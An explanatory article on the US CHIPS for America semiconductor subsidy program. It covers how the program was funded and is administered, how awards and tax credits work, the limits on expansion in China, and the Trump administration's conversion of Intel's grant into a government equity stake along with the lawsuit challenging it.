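# CHIPS for America and the CHIPS Program Office: US semiconductor subsidies and AI compute

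## The law, the money and the offices that run the program

CHIPS for America is the US Commerce Department's set of programs for rebuilding semiconductor manufacturing and research in the United States. Congress funded it through the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which gave the department $50 billion: $39 billion to subsidize factories and $11 billion for research. Two offices at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, manage the money. The CHIPS Program Office runs the factory subsidies and the CHIPS R&D Office runs the research. By mid-July 2026 the department had awarded 24 companies about $31.7 billion in direct funding (money other than loans) for 49 projects, according to *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress.

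The program matters for artificial intelligence because the processors that train and run large AI models are made in the most advanced chip factories, and in 2022 the United States had none operating at commercial scale.

### How a chip is made

Engineers design a chip with specialized software, laying out a circuit of billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. The software turns the layout into a set of patterns, one for each layer of the chip. A factory called a fab then builds the layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch away or add material where the light fell, and repeat the process for the next layer. The finished wafer carries many copies of the circuit.

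In the last stage, assembly, testing and packaging, a plant cuts the wafer into individual pieces (dies), tests them and encloses each one in a casing with electrical connections. Advanced packaging joins several dies closely together in one unit. AI accelerators, the processors built to train and run AI models, depend on it. An Nvidia GPU, for example, shares a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) notes that unfinished chips routinely cross borders between plants, so a country can have a fab and still depend on packaging plants abroad. Congress made packaging plants eligible for subsidies along with fabs.

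Chip companies once designed and made their own chips. As the work grew harder, they specialized, and many American firms now only design chips and pay a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to make them. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The United States still leads the world in chip design.

Logic chips process information and memory chips store it. Together they made up about 60% of world chip sales in 2024, according to GAO's *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025). The rest include sensors and analog chips. Analog chips convert real-world signals such as sound into digital form and back. The two main kinds of memory are DRAM, which holds the data a processor is working on, and flash, which keeps data when the power is off. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked in layers.

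The generation of a manufacturing process goes by the name of "node", and usually carries a label in nanometers. Smaller numbers mean newer processes and more transistors in the same space. GAO sorts nodes into three levels:

- Leading-edge chips come from the newest processes and are typically logic or memory. AI accelerators belong here.
- Current-generation chips go into a wide range of modern products, including much consumer electronics.
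- Mature-node chips come from older processes. Carmakers, medical-device firms and the military still buy them in large numbers, partly because a weapon or a power grid stays in service for decades. For logic, the CHIPS Act draws its own line for "legacy" chips at the 28-nanometer generation and older.

A shortage of older types of chips can stop a car plant, and a shortage of newer ones can delay a data center. Most of the program's later choices involve some tradeoff between the two types.

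### Why Congress acted

Nearly every account of the law mentions that the US share of world fabrication capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022. Those figures come from an industry report. The share would have fallen even if no American fab had closed, because Taiwan, South Korea and other East Asian economies were adding so much capacity. Other figures in the same report are better measures of the country's exposure. In 2022 American fabs made no leading-edge logic chips at commercial scale, and only 3% of the world's output of the two most common types of memory.

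Cost explains a good part of this. A new fab costs at least several billion dollars and takes two to five years to start operating. Some foreign governments have invested in their chip industries for decades, which lowers the cost of building there. A company choosing a site on cost alone had little reason to build in Ohio or New York.

A worldwide chip shortage began during the pandemic in 2020 and lasted through 2023, hitting carmakers, medical-equipment firms and many others. Fabs take years to build, so manufacturers could not quickly add capacity when demand jumped. The shortage also drew attention to how much of the industry was in Asia, which made and packaged about three-quarters of the world's chips as of 2022. Logic and memory production was especially concentrated in Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan was the greater worry because China claims the island, and a blockade or war there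 would cut off chips that no factory outside Asia could replace.

These arguments support different remedies. The shortage was a reason to build more mature-node capacity and more spare capacity generally. The Taiwan problem was a reason to build far more expensive leading-edge logic fabs in the United States. Members of Congress also wanted a domestic source of chips for weapons, and the Defense Department maintains many of its existing systems with current-generation and mature chips. The law covered all of these purposes and left Commerce to divide the money among them.

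### From the 2020 bills to the 2022 act

The name dates from June 2020, when members of both parties introduced the CHIPS for America Act in the House and the Senate. CHIPS stands for Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors. Congress folded the bill's main ideas into the annual defense policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, which took effect on January 1, 2021, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto.

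The defense law authorized the programs but did not appropriate money for them, which Congress does separately, so Commerce had no money for subsidies for nineteen months. Section 9902 let the Secretary of Commerce use grants, loans and loan guarantees to help pay for facilities that fabricate, assemble, test, package or research chips. Section 9906 set out the research programs.

The Senate voted for the money in June 2021 as part of the United States Innovation and Competition Act, a broad bill on competition with China, but the two chambers took another year to agree on a text. According to a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, chipmakers began recruiting in anticipation of subsidies as early as that Senate vote. A before-and-after comparison that starts in August 2022 therefore misses some of the subsidies' effect.

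President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on August 9, 2022. Its first division, the CHIPS Act of 2022, supplied the money and directed the Commerce Department to favor projects that would fill gaps in American production of both older and newer kinds of chips, or secure the chip supply for national security and critical infrastructure. It also created the Section 48D tax credit for investment in chip factories, which companies claim separately from any award.

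Congress has since changed the program's terms. A 2024 spending law moved part of the factory money to a military program. The Building Chips in America Act, also enacted in 2024, exempted certain subsidized projects from federal environmental and historic-preservation reviews. The 2025 budget law increased the tax credit.

### How the money divides

The 2022 act put money into four funds. Commerce received almost all of it.

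| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, manufacturing incentives | $39 billion | Building, expanding and modernizing chip, materials and equipment plants |
| Commerce, research | $11 billion | Semiconductor research, prototyping, packaging and measurement science |
| Defense Department | $2 billion | Moving military chip designs from laboratory to production |
| State Department | $500 million | Work with foreign governments on chip supply chains and secure telecommunications |
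| National Science Foundation | $200 million | Training semiconductor workers |

The sum is $52.7 billion, which official pages, NIST's *Funding Updates* among them, round to $52 billion.

Congress allowed Commerce to use up to $6 billion of the $39 billion to support loans and loan guarantees. The $6 billion covers the government's expected cost of lending, including defaults, so it can support up to $75 billion in credit.

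The 2024 spending law then took $3.5 billion from the $39 billion to fund the Secure Enclave, a program to give the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies a protected supply of leading-edge chips. That left $35.5 billion for the commercial incentives. The Pentagon oversees the program, and Intel holds the contract. Albon (2024), in *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*, described the program's aim as a production capability built around military requirements.

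The $11 billion pays for four research programs. The National Semiconductor Technology Center is supposed to be a public-private consortium where companies and universities share research facilities and build prototypes. The second program is the National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program. NIST runs a third on measurement, which fabs need to detect and correct flaws. The law also permits up to three new institutes in Manufacturing USA, a national network of industrial research partnerships. Commerce has since canceled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion and is restructuring the effort.

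Commerce does not control the smaller funds. The Defense Department uses its $2 billion for the Microelectronics Commons, a network of regional hubs in which universities, companies and laboratories turn chip research into prototypes the military can use. Participation in a hub was also a minor factor when Commerce chose which factory projects to fund. The State Department's International Technology Security and Innovation Fund pays for cooperation with other governments on securing chip supply chains and communications networks. The National Science Foundation's workforce fund supports education and training, because American schools were not producing enough technicians and engineers for the new fabs. A July 2023 industry report estimated that more than half of the industry's projected job growth by 2030 could go unfilled. Congress spread all three funds over yearly installments, the last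 in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

Commerce's own installments ended a year earlier, with fiscal year 2026. The department can still commit the money it already holds, but without a new appropriation the program is spending down a fixed sum. In October 2026, Commerce signed letters of intent for up to $389 million in research awards to four companies, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026).

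### The two offices and the Investment Accelerator

The CHIPS Program Office solicits applications for the manufacturing incentives, negotiates the awards and checks whether recipients have done what they promised. The CHIPS R&D Office oversees the four research programs and is responsible for an industrial advisory committee that the law requires. *CHIPS Act Funding Opportunities* (2026), a guide for applicants by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the Program Office as broadening its focus beyond fabs to include the supply chain that serves them.

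Under Biden, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Michael Schmidt director of the Program Office and Todd Fisher its chief investment officer. Eric Lin ran the R&D Office on an interim basis until NIST named Lora Weiss the office's director in June 2023 (Nextgov, *NIST unveils new leadership team to drive semiconductor innovation*, 2023).

The Trump administration put an investment banker, Bill Frauenhofer, in charge of the Program Office in July 2025. He had been global head of semiconductor investment banking at Morgan Stanley. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints Bill Frauenhofer as Director* (2025) presented the hire as a way to get taxpayers "much better deals" than the previous administration had. By July 2026 he had a broader title, executive director for semiconductor innovation and investment, and he was still speaking for the program in October 2026. He now announces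 research awards as well as factory awards, which suggests that the Program Office and the R&D Office work more closely under him than they did under Biden. The R&D Office has its own head. The most recent dated record, NIST (2026), listed Eric Forsythe as acting director in March 2026.

On March 31, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14255, which created the United States Investment Accelerator within the Commerce Department and put it in charge of the CHIPS Program Office. The Accelerator is also meant to help companies investing more than $1 billion in the country. A White House fact sheet listed better CHIPS Act deals among the Accelerator's objectives. Earlier that month, Trump had told Congress to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act and use the remaining money to reduce debt. Congress did not repeal the act, and the administration began renegotiating deals instead.

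Michael Grimes, another Morgan Stanley banker, ran the Accelerator until January 2026. Hoffman (2026) reported in *Top Trump administration dealmaker Michael Grimes returns to Silicon Valley* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would take over the work, and that the unit had operated without formal authorization from Congress. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) named Andrew Silberstein, a real estate and private equity investor, as executive director. Lutnick was still secretary in December 2026.

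It is hard to tell from outside how closely the Accelerator directs the chip program day to day. Commerce's announcement of Silberstein's appointment focuses on the more than $1 trillion in investments that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan promised in trade talks, and doesn't mention the CHIPS Program Office. GAO's August 2026 audit treats the office, which is within NIST, as responsible for overseeing awards. The legal duties have not moved, but the secretary and a small group of financiers now have more of the power to set terms. An executive order created that arrangement, and a later president could undo it with another.

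### The goals for 2030

In February 2023, as it opened the first round of applications, the Program Office published "Vision for Success", a short paper on what the factory money should achieve by the end of the decade. It set four goals:

- For leading-edge logic, the country should have at least two new large-scale clusters of fabs. A cluster means several commercial-scale fabs close together, with suppliers, research facilities and a skilled workforce nearby.
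- For advanced packaging, it should have multiple high-volume plants.
- For leading-edge memory, American fabs should produce DRAM in high volume and at a competitive cost.
- For current-generation and mature chips, it should have more capacity in the types that matter most to the economy and national security.

Only the first of these goals includes a number, and it doesn't specify how many wafers the two clusters must produce. The memory goal is demanding because it refers to cost, and a fab that survives only on subsidy would not meet it. Any increase in the right types of chips would meet the literal wording of the mature-chip goal. A second paper, in June 2023, covered materials and manufacturing equipment.

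Commerce estimates that the subsidized logic projects will raise the US share of the world's leading-edge logic manufacturing to 20% by 2030, up from zero in 2022. People often quote this figure as the program's target, but it is not among the 2023 goals. It covers only logic, so the country could reach 20% and still import the memory that its AI accelerators need.

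## How an award is made, paid out and enforced

A company that wins a CHIPS award pays for its own construction first. Commerce then reimburses it each time the company proves that it has finished an agreed piece of work. Before the first payment, the company applies, signs a non-binding preliminary agreement, goes through months of checks and signs a final contract, and the deal can stall at any of these steps.

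### From application to contract

The CHIPS Program Office invites applications through a notice of funding opportunity, which sets out who may apply and how the office will judge applications. The first notice, in February 2023, covered fabs and packaging plants. In June 2023, Commerce added suppliers of materials and equipment whose projects cost at least $300 million. A second notice, in September 2023, was for smaller suppliers. Commerce reopened it in October 2025 to supplier projects of any size, and initial proposals are due by November 1, 2026.

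Applicants under the first notice had to identify likely customers, disclose security risks, map their suppliers and show that they could keep the plant running without further help. According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025), officials checked the answers against market data, visited sites, interviewed potential customers and hired outside consultants. They weighed six criteria and gave the most weight to a project's effect on economic and national security. By July 2025, Commerce had chosen 40 projects from 103 applications.

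An applicant that passes this review signs a nonbinding preliminary memorandum of terms, which gives a proposed amount and the main conditions. Officials then examine the company's finances and plans in detail (due diligence) and negotiate the final contract, whose terms may differ.

The pace varied widely, according to dates collected by the Congressional Research Service. Commerce signed its first memorandum in December 2023 and announced its first final award in September 2024, nineteen months after the first notice. Intel took eight months to go from memorandum to award. Hemlock Semiconductor, which makes the purified silicon used to produce wafers, took eleven weeks and finished just before President Biden left office. Powerex, a Pennsylvania company that packages power chips, waited about a year and a half for its $3 million.

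In mid-July 2026, ten companies still had a memorandum but no final award. Their proposed awards totaled about $1.3 billion, more than half of it for Wolfspeed.

### Wolfspeed's unfinished award

Wolfspeed, based in North Carolina, makes silicon carbide, a material for chips that handle high power in electric cars, weapons and data centers. In October 2024 it signed a memorandum for up to $750 million toward plants in North Carolina and New York.

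Under the conditions described in Wolfspeed (2024), the company had to borrow another $750 million from a group led by the investment firm Apollo, refinance three sets of notes before they came due, put off $120 million in interest and raise up to $300 million more without borrowing. Commerce and the lenders also had to agree on what each could claim if the company failed.

WFAE (2025) reported that in May 2025 Wolfspeed's chair was still describing a "constructive dialog" with the Program Office. The company filed for bankruptcy the next month. It emerged in September 2025 with 70% less debt, but the Congressional Research Service still listed its award as unfinalized in June 2026, and GAO's count of awards through July 15 does not include it.

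In October 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, offered Wolfspeed a conditional loan of up to $1.5 billion, separate from the CHIPS award, in return for the right to buy up to 7.5% of the company. Dina (2026), in *Wolfspeed loan*, reported that the money would first repay notes due in 2030.

The staged process protected the government, because Commerce had paid nothing under the proposed award when Wolfspeed went bankrupt. It also means that companies in financial trouble, which most need a grant, are the least likely to pass due diligence. In mid-2026 Commerce gave Bosch, the German manufacturer, a final award of $225 million to make silicon carbide chips in California, so silicon carbide was probably not the obstacle to Wolfspeed's award.

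### Milestones, deadlines and profit sharing

A final contract sets milestones for the project, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. Across the first 40 projects, GAO counted 161 milestones, running from November 2024 to October 2033.

The contracts use three kinds of date. The anticipated completion date is a forecast, and a company that misses it can still collect the payment later. The due date is the last day the company can finish the milestone and still earn the payment. If the company has not completed the whole project by the clawback date, Commerce may demand back money it has already paid.

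Commerce can also agree to move the dates. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) describes one company that got two extra years to complete two projects. The company told GAO it wanted to add a third project elsewhere, which it could bring into operation sooner. That may well have been a good trade for the public, but it means a deadline binds a company only if Commerce is willing to enforce it.

Larger awards usually came with an upside-sharing agreement, under which the company pays the government part of any profit above a set threshold. Commerce obtained these agreements for 27 of the first 40 projects. Commerce aimed to give each project just enough to make the company's own investment worthwhile, and it relied on the applicant's profit forecast to set that amount. An applicant could therefore justify a larger grant by forecasting lower profits, a problem the agreements address.

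Suppose a company privately expects a fab to earn $10 billion but tells Commerce $6 billion, and the contract sets the threshold at $8 billion. If the fab earns $10 billion, the company owes a share of the $2 billion above the threshold. At 22%, the median rate in the agreements, that comes to $440 million. An honest forecast would have produced a higher threshold and probably no payment.

The deterrent is weaker when a company understates its expected profits only slightly. Commerce set the thresholds well above projected profits and did not expect to collect, so the company could still owe nothing. By April 2026, Commerce had removed the agreements from two projects and revised the agreement for a third.

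### The tax credit and state incentives

For many projects the Section 48D credit is worth more than the grant. A company claims it on its tax return for money spent on qualifying buildings and equipment, and can take it as cash if it owes no tax. No official has to decide that the project deserves it. The rate is 25% for property that went into service by the end of 2025 and 35% for property that goes into service later.

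An illustrative fab costs $20 billion, of which $16 billion qualifies for the credit. Grants of around 10% of cost were common under Biden. Commerce Secretary Lutnick has said 4% or less is more appropriate.

| Federal support | 25% credit, 10% grant | 35% credit, 4% grant |
|---|---|---|
| Section 48D credit | $4.0 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Grant | $2.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Total | $6.0 billion | $6.4 billion |

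The company ends up with $400 million more, even though the grant is smaller. The share that Commerce negotiates also falls from a third of the total to an eighth, so the department can attach milestones and other conditions to less of the money.

Companies can also get the higher rate on some investments they had already decided to make. The rate depends on when property enters service, so a fab that a company began in 2022 and equips in 2026 can qualify for 35% on the new equipment. Commerce considered the expected credit when it set award amounts, but it signed most of the awards before Congress raised the rate in July 2025.

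Wolfspeed never got its CHIPS grant, but it qualified for the tax credit, which required only that it had already spent the money on its plants. The company received $192.1 million in credit refunds and interest in March 2025, according to Wolfspeed (2025), and another $698.6 million that December, two months after it left bankruptcy. Together, the two payments were larger than the grant would have been.

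States add their own incentives. New York agreed in 2020 to reimburse Wolfspeed for up to $500 million of the cost of its fab in Marcy. The conditions, listed in the *Commitments and Contingencies* note to the company's accounts, include maintaining local employment and paying for local research over a 13-year agreement. New York has also promised Micron up to $5.5 billion over twenty years. A $500 million state grant would bring public support for the illustrative fab to $6.9 billion, about 35% of its cost. Commerce took expected state aid into account when it set its awards, so generous state aid may have saved the federal government some money as well as helping the company.

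To qualify for the credit, a company must begin construction by December 31, 2026, though it can finish years later. Congress had not extended the deadline as of July 2026, when the Congressional Research Service listed an extension among the options for lawmakers. If the deadline stands, a fab begun in 2027 will get no credit, and a 4% grant would replace little of it.

### Limits on expansion in China

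The CHIPS Act restricts what recipients may do in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, because Congress did not want the subsidies to free up company funds for new fabs in China. Commerce set the details of these guardrails in a final rule in September 2023.

For ten years from the date of its award, a recipient may not materially expand its chipmaking capacity in any of the four countries. An expansion is material if it involves building a new plant, or adding clean-room or other physical space that increases an existing plant's capacity by more than 5%. Because the rule limits added space, Samsung and SK hynix, which run large memory fabs in China, can raise output there by installing better equipment in existing buildings, though US export controls may still stop them from buying it.

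The expansion limits are looser for older chips, called legacy chips. A recipient may expand an existing legacy chip plant by up to 10%. It may expand further or build a new plant if at least 85% of the output goes into products used in the host country. Commerce excluded some older chips, including those made to withstand radiation, from these looser limits because of their military importance.

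The guardrails also bar joint research and technology licensing with "foreign entities of concern", such as companies under Chinese government control, where the technology raises national security concerns. Work on international technical standards is exempt.

A company that breaks either limit may have to return its entire award. This threat is much stronger for a company with billions in direct funding than for a supplier with $20 million. The tax credit has its own ten-year limit on expansion in the same countries, so a company that declines a grant and claims only the credit is still restricted.

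### The "everything bagel" dispute

The best-known criticism of the program appeared weeks after the first notice, in Ezra Klein's April 2023 *New York Times* column "The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism". Klein argued that the administration was adding too many other goals to a hard industrial project. The notice asked large applicants for childcare plans and asked about disadvantaged workers, small and minority-owned suppliers, environmental responsibility and community investment. Klein thought many of these aims were worthwhile on their own, but he objected that nobody seemed to be weighing their combined burden when building a fab in the United States was already slow and expensive.

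Congress set some of those conditions. The statute requires applicants to commit to worker and community investment, including paid training and programs that expand employment for economically disadvantaged people. Congress also applied federal prevailing-wage rules to construction. Biden added other aims, such as linking projects to underserved regions, in an August 2022 executive order.

Commerce itself added the childcare requirement, which applied to companies seeking more than $150 million. Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, defended it as a way to find workers, arguing that the industry needed to employ more women and would not attract and keep them without childcare. The argument is reasonable, but a company short of staff has a motive to offer childcare even without the requirement.

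Environmental review was a more concrete source of delay. Federal funding can trigger a review under the National Environmental Policy Act, a 1970 law. The Building Chips in America Act of October 2024 exempted projects that began construction by the end of that year, received only loans or loan guarantees, or received grants of no more than 10% of their cost. When it became law, Commerce had announced one final award. Even with the exemption, Micron's plan to fill more than 200 acres of wetlands in New York required a review.

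The Trump administration has since dropped some of the conditions. By April 2026, nine companies had amended the workforce terms of their awards, and the changes included removing childcare requirements. The reopened notice for suppliers has no separate criterion for broader social benefits. GAO found that the agency gave the greatest weight to economic and national security under both administrations.

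The available evidence does not show that the social conditions slowed the program much. Companies that publicly explained their construction delays mostly cited uncertainty about funding, shortages of skilled labor and weak demand. One applicant complained in 2024 that the award process was slower and more complicated than expected. Final awards did not speed up after the conditions loosened, although the new administration was also renegotiating old deals, which takes time. Klein was right that each added requirement gives officials more to check, but that burden is hard to separate from the ordinary work of vetting a multibillion-dollar contract.

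### Where the money went

Four companies held 83% of the direct funding in July 2025. The table groups the 19 recipients at that date by main business, using GAO's figures.

| Recipients | Main products of the funded projects | Direct funding |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, TSMC, Micron, Samsung | Leading-edge logic and memory | $25.6 billion |
| Texas Instruments, GlobalFoundries | Current-generation and mature-node chips | $3.2 billion |
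| SK hynix, Amkor | Advanced packaging | $0.9 billion |
| GlobalWafers, Hemlock, Entegris, Corning, Edwards | Wafers, materials and equipment | $0.9 billion |
| Six smaller recipients | Specialty chips and packaging parts | $0.4 billion |

The Congressional Research Service calculated that about 59% of the money went to leading-edge logic projects, 20% to leading-edge memory and 10% to current-generation and mature-node chips. Texas Instruments is using its $1.6 billion for fabs in Texas and Utah. GlobalFoundries has a similar sum for projects in New York and Vermont, and its project in Malta, New York, includes an agreement to supply General Motors, according to NIST's *CHIPS Program Office Awards*.

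In October 2026 Commerce agreed to let GlobalFoundries move up to $955 million of its award toward modernizing and expanding its existing plants, Semiconductor Today reported. The company raised its planned investment in those plants to $5 billion, and the total award stayed the same. The award originally allocated $955 million to "Fab 8.2" in Malta, apparently the new fab it was meant to help build. If so, the money now supports parts for data centers and advanced packaging instead of a new building.

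Small supplier awards can matter more than their size suggests. Edwards received $18 million to make dry vacuum pumps, which every fab needs and no American plant produced. Commerce expects the factory to meet demand from all existing and planned US fabs for several years. The newer supplier awards are less closely tied to chipmaking. Of the nine projects Commerce added between August 2025 and mid-July 2026, seven involve rare earths, magnets or other critical minerals.

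Thirteen companies also won awards totaling $296 million for training and recruitment. Excluding Intel, which has a special arrangement, they had drawn only $11.2 million of about $231 million by April 2026.

### How much Commerce has paid

By April 2026 Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had awarded, or 42%. Much of the money paid went to Intel. An August 2025 amendment removed Intel's remaining milestones and treated its projects as complete, and the company has now received its full $7.865 billion. Excluding Intel, Commerce had paid about $5.2 billion of $23.3 billion, or 22%.

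The recent pace was slower still. Total payments rose by about $7.1 billion between July 2025 and April 2026, of which about $5.7 billion went to Intel and roughly $1.4 billion to all other recipients together. Some projects run until 2033 and Commerce pays as companies build, so the slow pace is not necessarily a sign of trouble.

Milestones are a better measure of progress. Excluding Intel, eleven companies had completed 24 milestones and been paid for them. They finished about half by the anticipated date and all by the due date. Another 125 milestones were still in progress, nine of them past their anticipated dates. None had reached its due date, so Commerce had not yet had to choose between refusing to pay for a late milestone and changing the contract.

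## Shares in exchange for grants, and the redirected research money

On March 4, 2025, President Trump asked Congress to repeal the CHIPS Act. He called it a "horrible, horrible thing" and said that companies did not spend their awards on fabs and that tariffs would work better. Congress did not act, so the administration turned to the contracts that Biden's officials had signed, which promised about $30.7 billion to 19 companies.

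### The 4% yardstick

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick told the Senate Appropriations Committee that some of those contracts could be improved, and suggested that a grant should cover about 4% or less of a project's cost. Of the first 40 projects, only two had direct funding worth 5% or less of their expected capital spending.

A grant's share of a project's cost falls if the government pays less or if the company promises to invest more. TSMC and Micron both brought the share below 4% by promising more, and Micron received an extra $275 million from Commerce as part of its revision. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that Commerce had publicly reduced or withdrawn. Samsung's $4.7 billion grant still came to 12.8% of its planned $37 billion investment in Texas.

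The yardstick has therefore not visibly saved any public money. Its value depends on whether TSMC and Micron follow through on the larger investments, and whether they would have made them anyway. The AI boom gave both companies commercial reasons to expand.

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Commerce amended its agreements with 14 companies. Many of the changes were small, such as moving one company's project to a different parcel of land in the same state, but Intel's amendment changed the whole basis of its award.

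### How Intel's grant became stock

Intel was the world's largest chipmaker for more than two decades, and until 2021 it made chips almost entirely for itself. That year it announced a foundry business to make chips for other companies, which required enormous spending on new fabs. Much of what follows comes from Paisner's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), an Intel shareholder's lawsuit to undo the government's stake.

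Intel signed a preliminary memorandum for up to $8.5 billion in March 2024. The final award, in November 2024, was for $7.865 billion and covered projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. In September 2024 Intel had also won up to $3 billion, later $3.2 billion, for the Secure Enclave, the protected supply of chips for defense and intelligence agencies. The terms of that award are not public.

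Intel lost $16.6 billion in one quarter of 2024, and its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, left that December. In the same week, its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, called the CHIPS contract "ironclad".

By late June 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion and was waiting for another $850 million it had requested. In July its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, slowed construction in Ohio to keep spending in line with demand. Biden had singled out the Ohio site in his 2022 State of the Union address while urging Congress to pass the act. Under the original contract, slowing construction would also have delayed payments to Intel.

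On August 7, 2025, Trump called on Tan to resign over his business ties to China. Tan went to the White House four days later. Trump said afterward that he had told Tan the United States "should be given 10% of Intel", and that Tan had said he would consider it.

A Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, then took the offer to Intel. According to Intel's notes of their call, described by Stan (2026) in *'Rejection will have consequences'*, he warned Zinsner against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusing would have consequences he could not predict. He also suggested that the directors consider the value of having the administration on their side, including with customers. The board's minutes describe the proposed economic terms as unattractive in their current form. Two days later, on August 22, the directors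 approved the deal.

### The terms of the exchange

Intel agreed to issue the government 433.3 million new shares, 9.9% of its shares outstanding, for $8.9 billion. The price of $20.47 per share was below the market price. The government paid with money it had already awarded: the remaining $5.7 billion of the CHIPS grant and the $3.2 billion for the Secure Enclave. Intel put the shares that correspond to the Secure Enclave money in escrow with a third party, to be released as the government makes those payments.

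The government gets no seat on the board and no special access to information. It must vote its shares as the board recommends, with limited exceptions.

Commerce also received a warrant, a right to buy about 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business drops below 51% before late August 2030. If that happened, at the late-November 2026 price of $57.40, the government could buy the stock for about $9 billion less than its market value, at the expense of the other shareholders. The warrant works as a penalty for selling the foundry that grows as Intel's share price rises.

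In return, Commerce gave up most of its control over what Intel builds with the grant. It counted the projects as complete because Intel had already spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. According to GAO, Intel no longer has to report progress on the milestones the amendment removed. Commerce also dropped its rights to reclaim the first $2.2 billion and to share in Intel's profits. The change probably matters most for Ohio, since Intel expected its newest Arizona fab to start high-volume production by the end of 2025. If Intel delays Ohio further, Commerce has no unpaid grant money to withhold.

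### The case for the stake

The most visible benefit is financial. The shares that Commerce took for $8.9 billion were worth about $44.6 billion on July 15, 2026, at $102.99 each. In late October the stock had its worst day since 1974. It closed at $57.40 on November 27, which made the stake worth close to $25 billion, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). That is still about 2.8 times the purchase price, while an ordinary grant would have returned nothing unless Intel's profits had passed the threshold for sharing. But the gain is unrealized, and the stake's fall of almost $20 billion in four and a half months shows how exposed the government is to one company's stock.

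The strategic argument for the deal concerns Intel's foundry. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump believed making more chips at home would help the country keep its lead over China in AI. TSMC and Samsung also build advanced fabs in the United States, but Tan describes Intel as the only company that both develops and manufactures leading-edge logic there. If Intel sold or closed its foundry, the United States would depend on foreign companies for new manufacturing processes, even in domestic fabs. Zinsner has said the deal was meant to discourage a sale.

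Intel's prospects improved. By May 2026 Apple and Tesla were showing interest in its manufacturing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intel CEO Who Won Over Trump and Musk Now Needs a Breakthrough* (2026). In June Trump said Apple had agreed to buy Intel chips, and Intel's stock rose, according to Wheatley's *President Trump claims Apple has agreed to buy chips from Intel* (2026).

Demand for Intel's processors was also recovering, so it is hard to know how much of this to credit to the government's stake. If the administration did help Intel win customers, as Shapiro had hinted it could, that would make the stake more valuable but also strengthen the critics' warning about favoritism. Intel's competitors for foundry work include TSMC and Samsung, whose CHIPS awards the Commerce Department also oversees.

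### The Paisner lawsuit

Richard Paisner sued Lutnick, the Commerce Department and Intel's directors in Delaware's Court of Chancery in March 2026. He brought a derivative action, a suit on the company's behalf, and wants the court to cancel the government's shares. Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reported that Commerce moved the case to federal court in April. On May 21, Intel and Commerce each asked Judge Richard Andrews to dismiss it, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). The court has scheduled a hearing for December 10, 2026.

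Paisner's broadest claim is that no law lets the government take stock in Intel. The CHIPS Act authorizes financial assistance such as grants and loans, and he argues that only Congress can make a federal agency part-owner of a public company. The Justice Department, which represents Commerce, argues that the act expressly allows the arrangement. When Intel announced the deal, it warned investors that a court, Congress or the executive branch might later find all or part of it unauthorized.

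He also argues that Intel received nothing of value, because the government only promised money it already owed. Trump helped this argument by posting that he had "paid zero" for the shares. The argument is strong for the Secure Enclave money, which the government still pays on its original terms, but weaker for the CHIPS grant. Intel had asked for only $850 million of the outstanding $5.7 billion, and under the original contract much of the rest depended on work it had yet to finish. The deal gave Intel that money early and removed the risk of having to return the earlier payments.

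The third claim is that the directors gave in to extortion and failed in their duty to shareholders. Paisner points to Trump's attack on Tan and to the voting agreement, which protects the directors' own seats. He adds that Skadden, the law firm advising Intel, had promised $100 million of free legal work to causes the administration supported. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

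The internal notes support Paisner's account of the pressure, but they are weaker evidence that accepting the deal was a bad decision for Intel. Otherwise, Intel would have had to fight the government for the money after a year of heavy losses, while the president was demanding the chief executive's removal. A reasonable board could have accepted poor terms in that position, which is also why the episode worries people with no financial stake in Intel. A commentator for the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed the suit as a check that Congress had failed to provide, and counted about 30 deals in which the administration had taken or sought a similar financial interest in companies.

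### Equity in other factory awards

Commerce has not asked every recipient for shares. GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that the government had taken none of its stock. One other existing recipient gave Commerce a warrant, but GAO withheld the company's name because the terms are proprietary.

Equity is more common in the newer awards, and Commerce now considers how much a company will offer when it sets the amount. USA Rare Earth, which is building a mine in Texas and expanding its magnet production, gave Commerce $277 million in stock for $277 million in direct funding. It also gave warrants worth about $302 million for a $1.3 billion loan. Vulcan Elements and affiliates of Crucible Metals also gave equity. GAO reports no equity from Bosch or Powerex.

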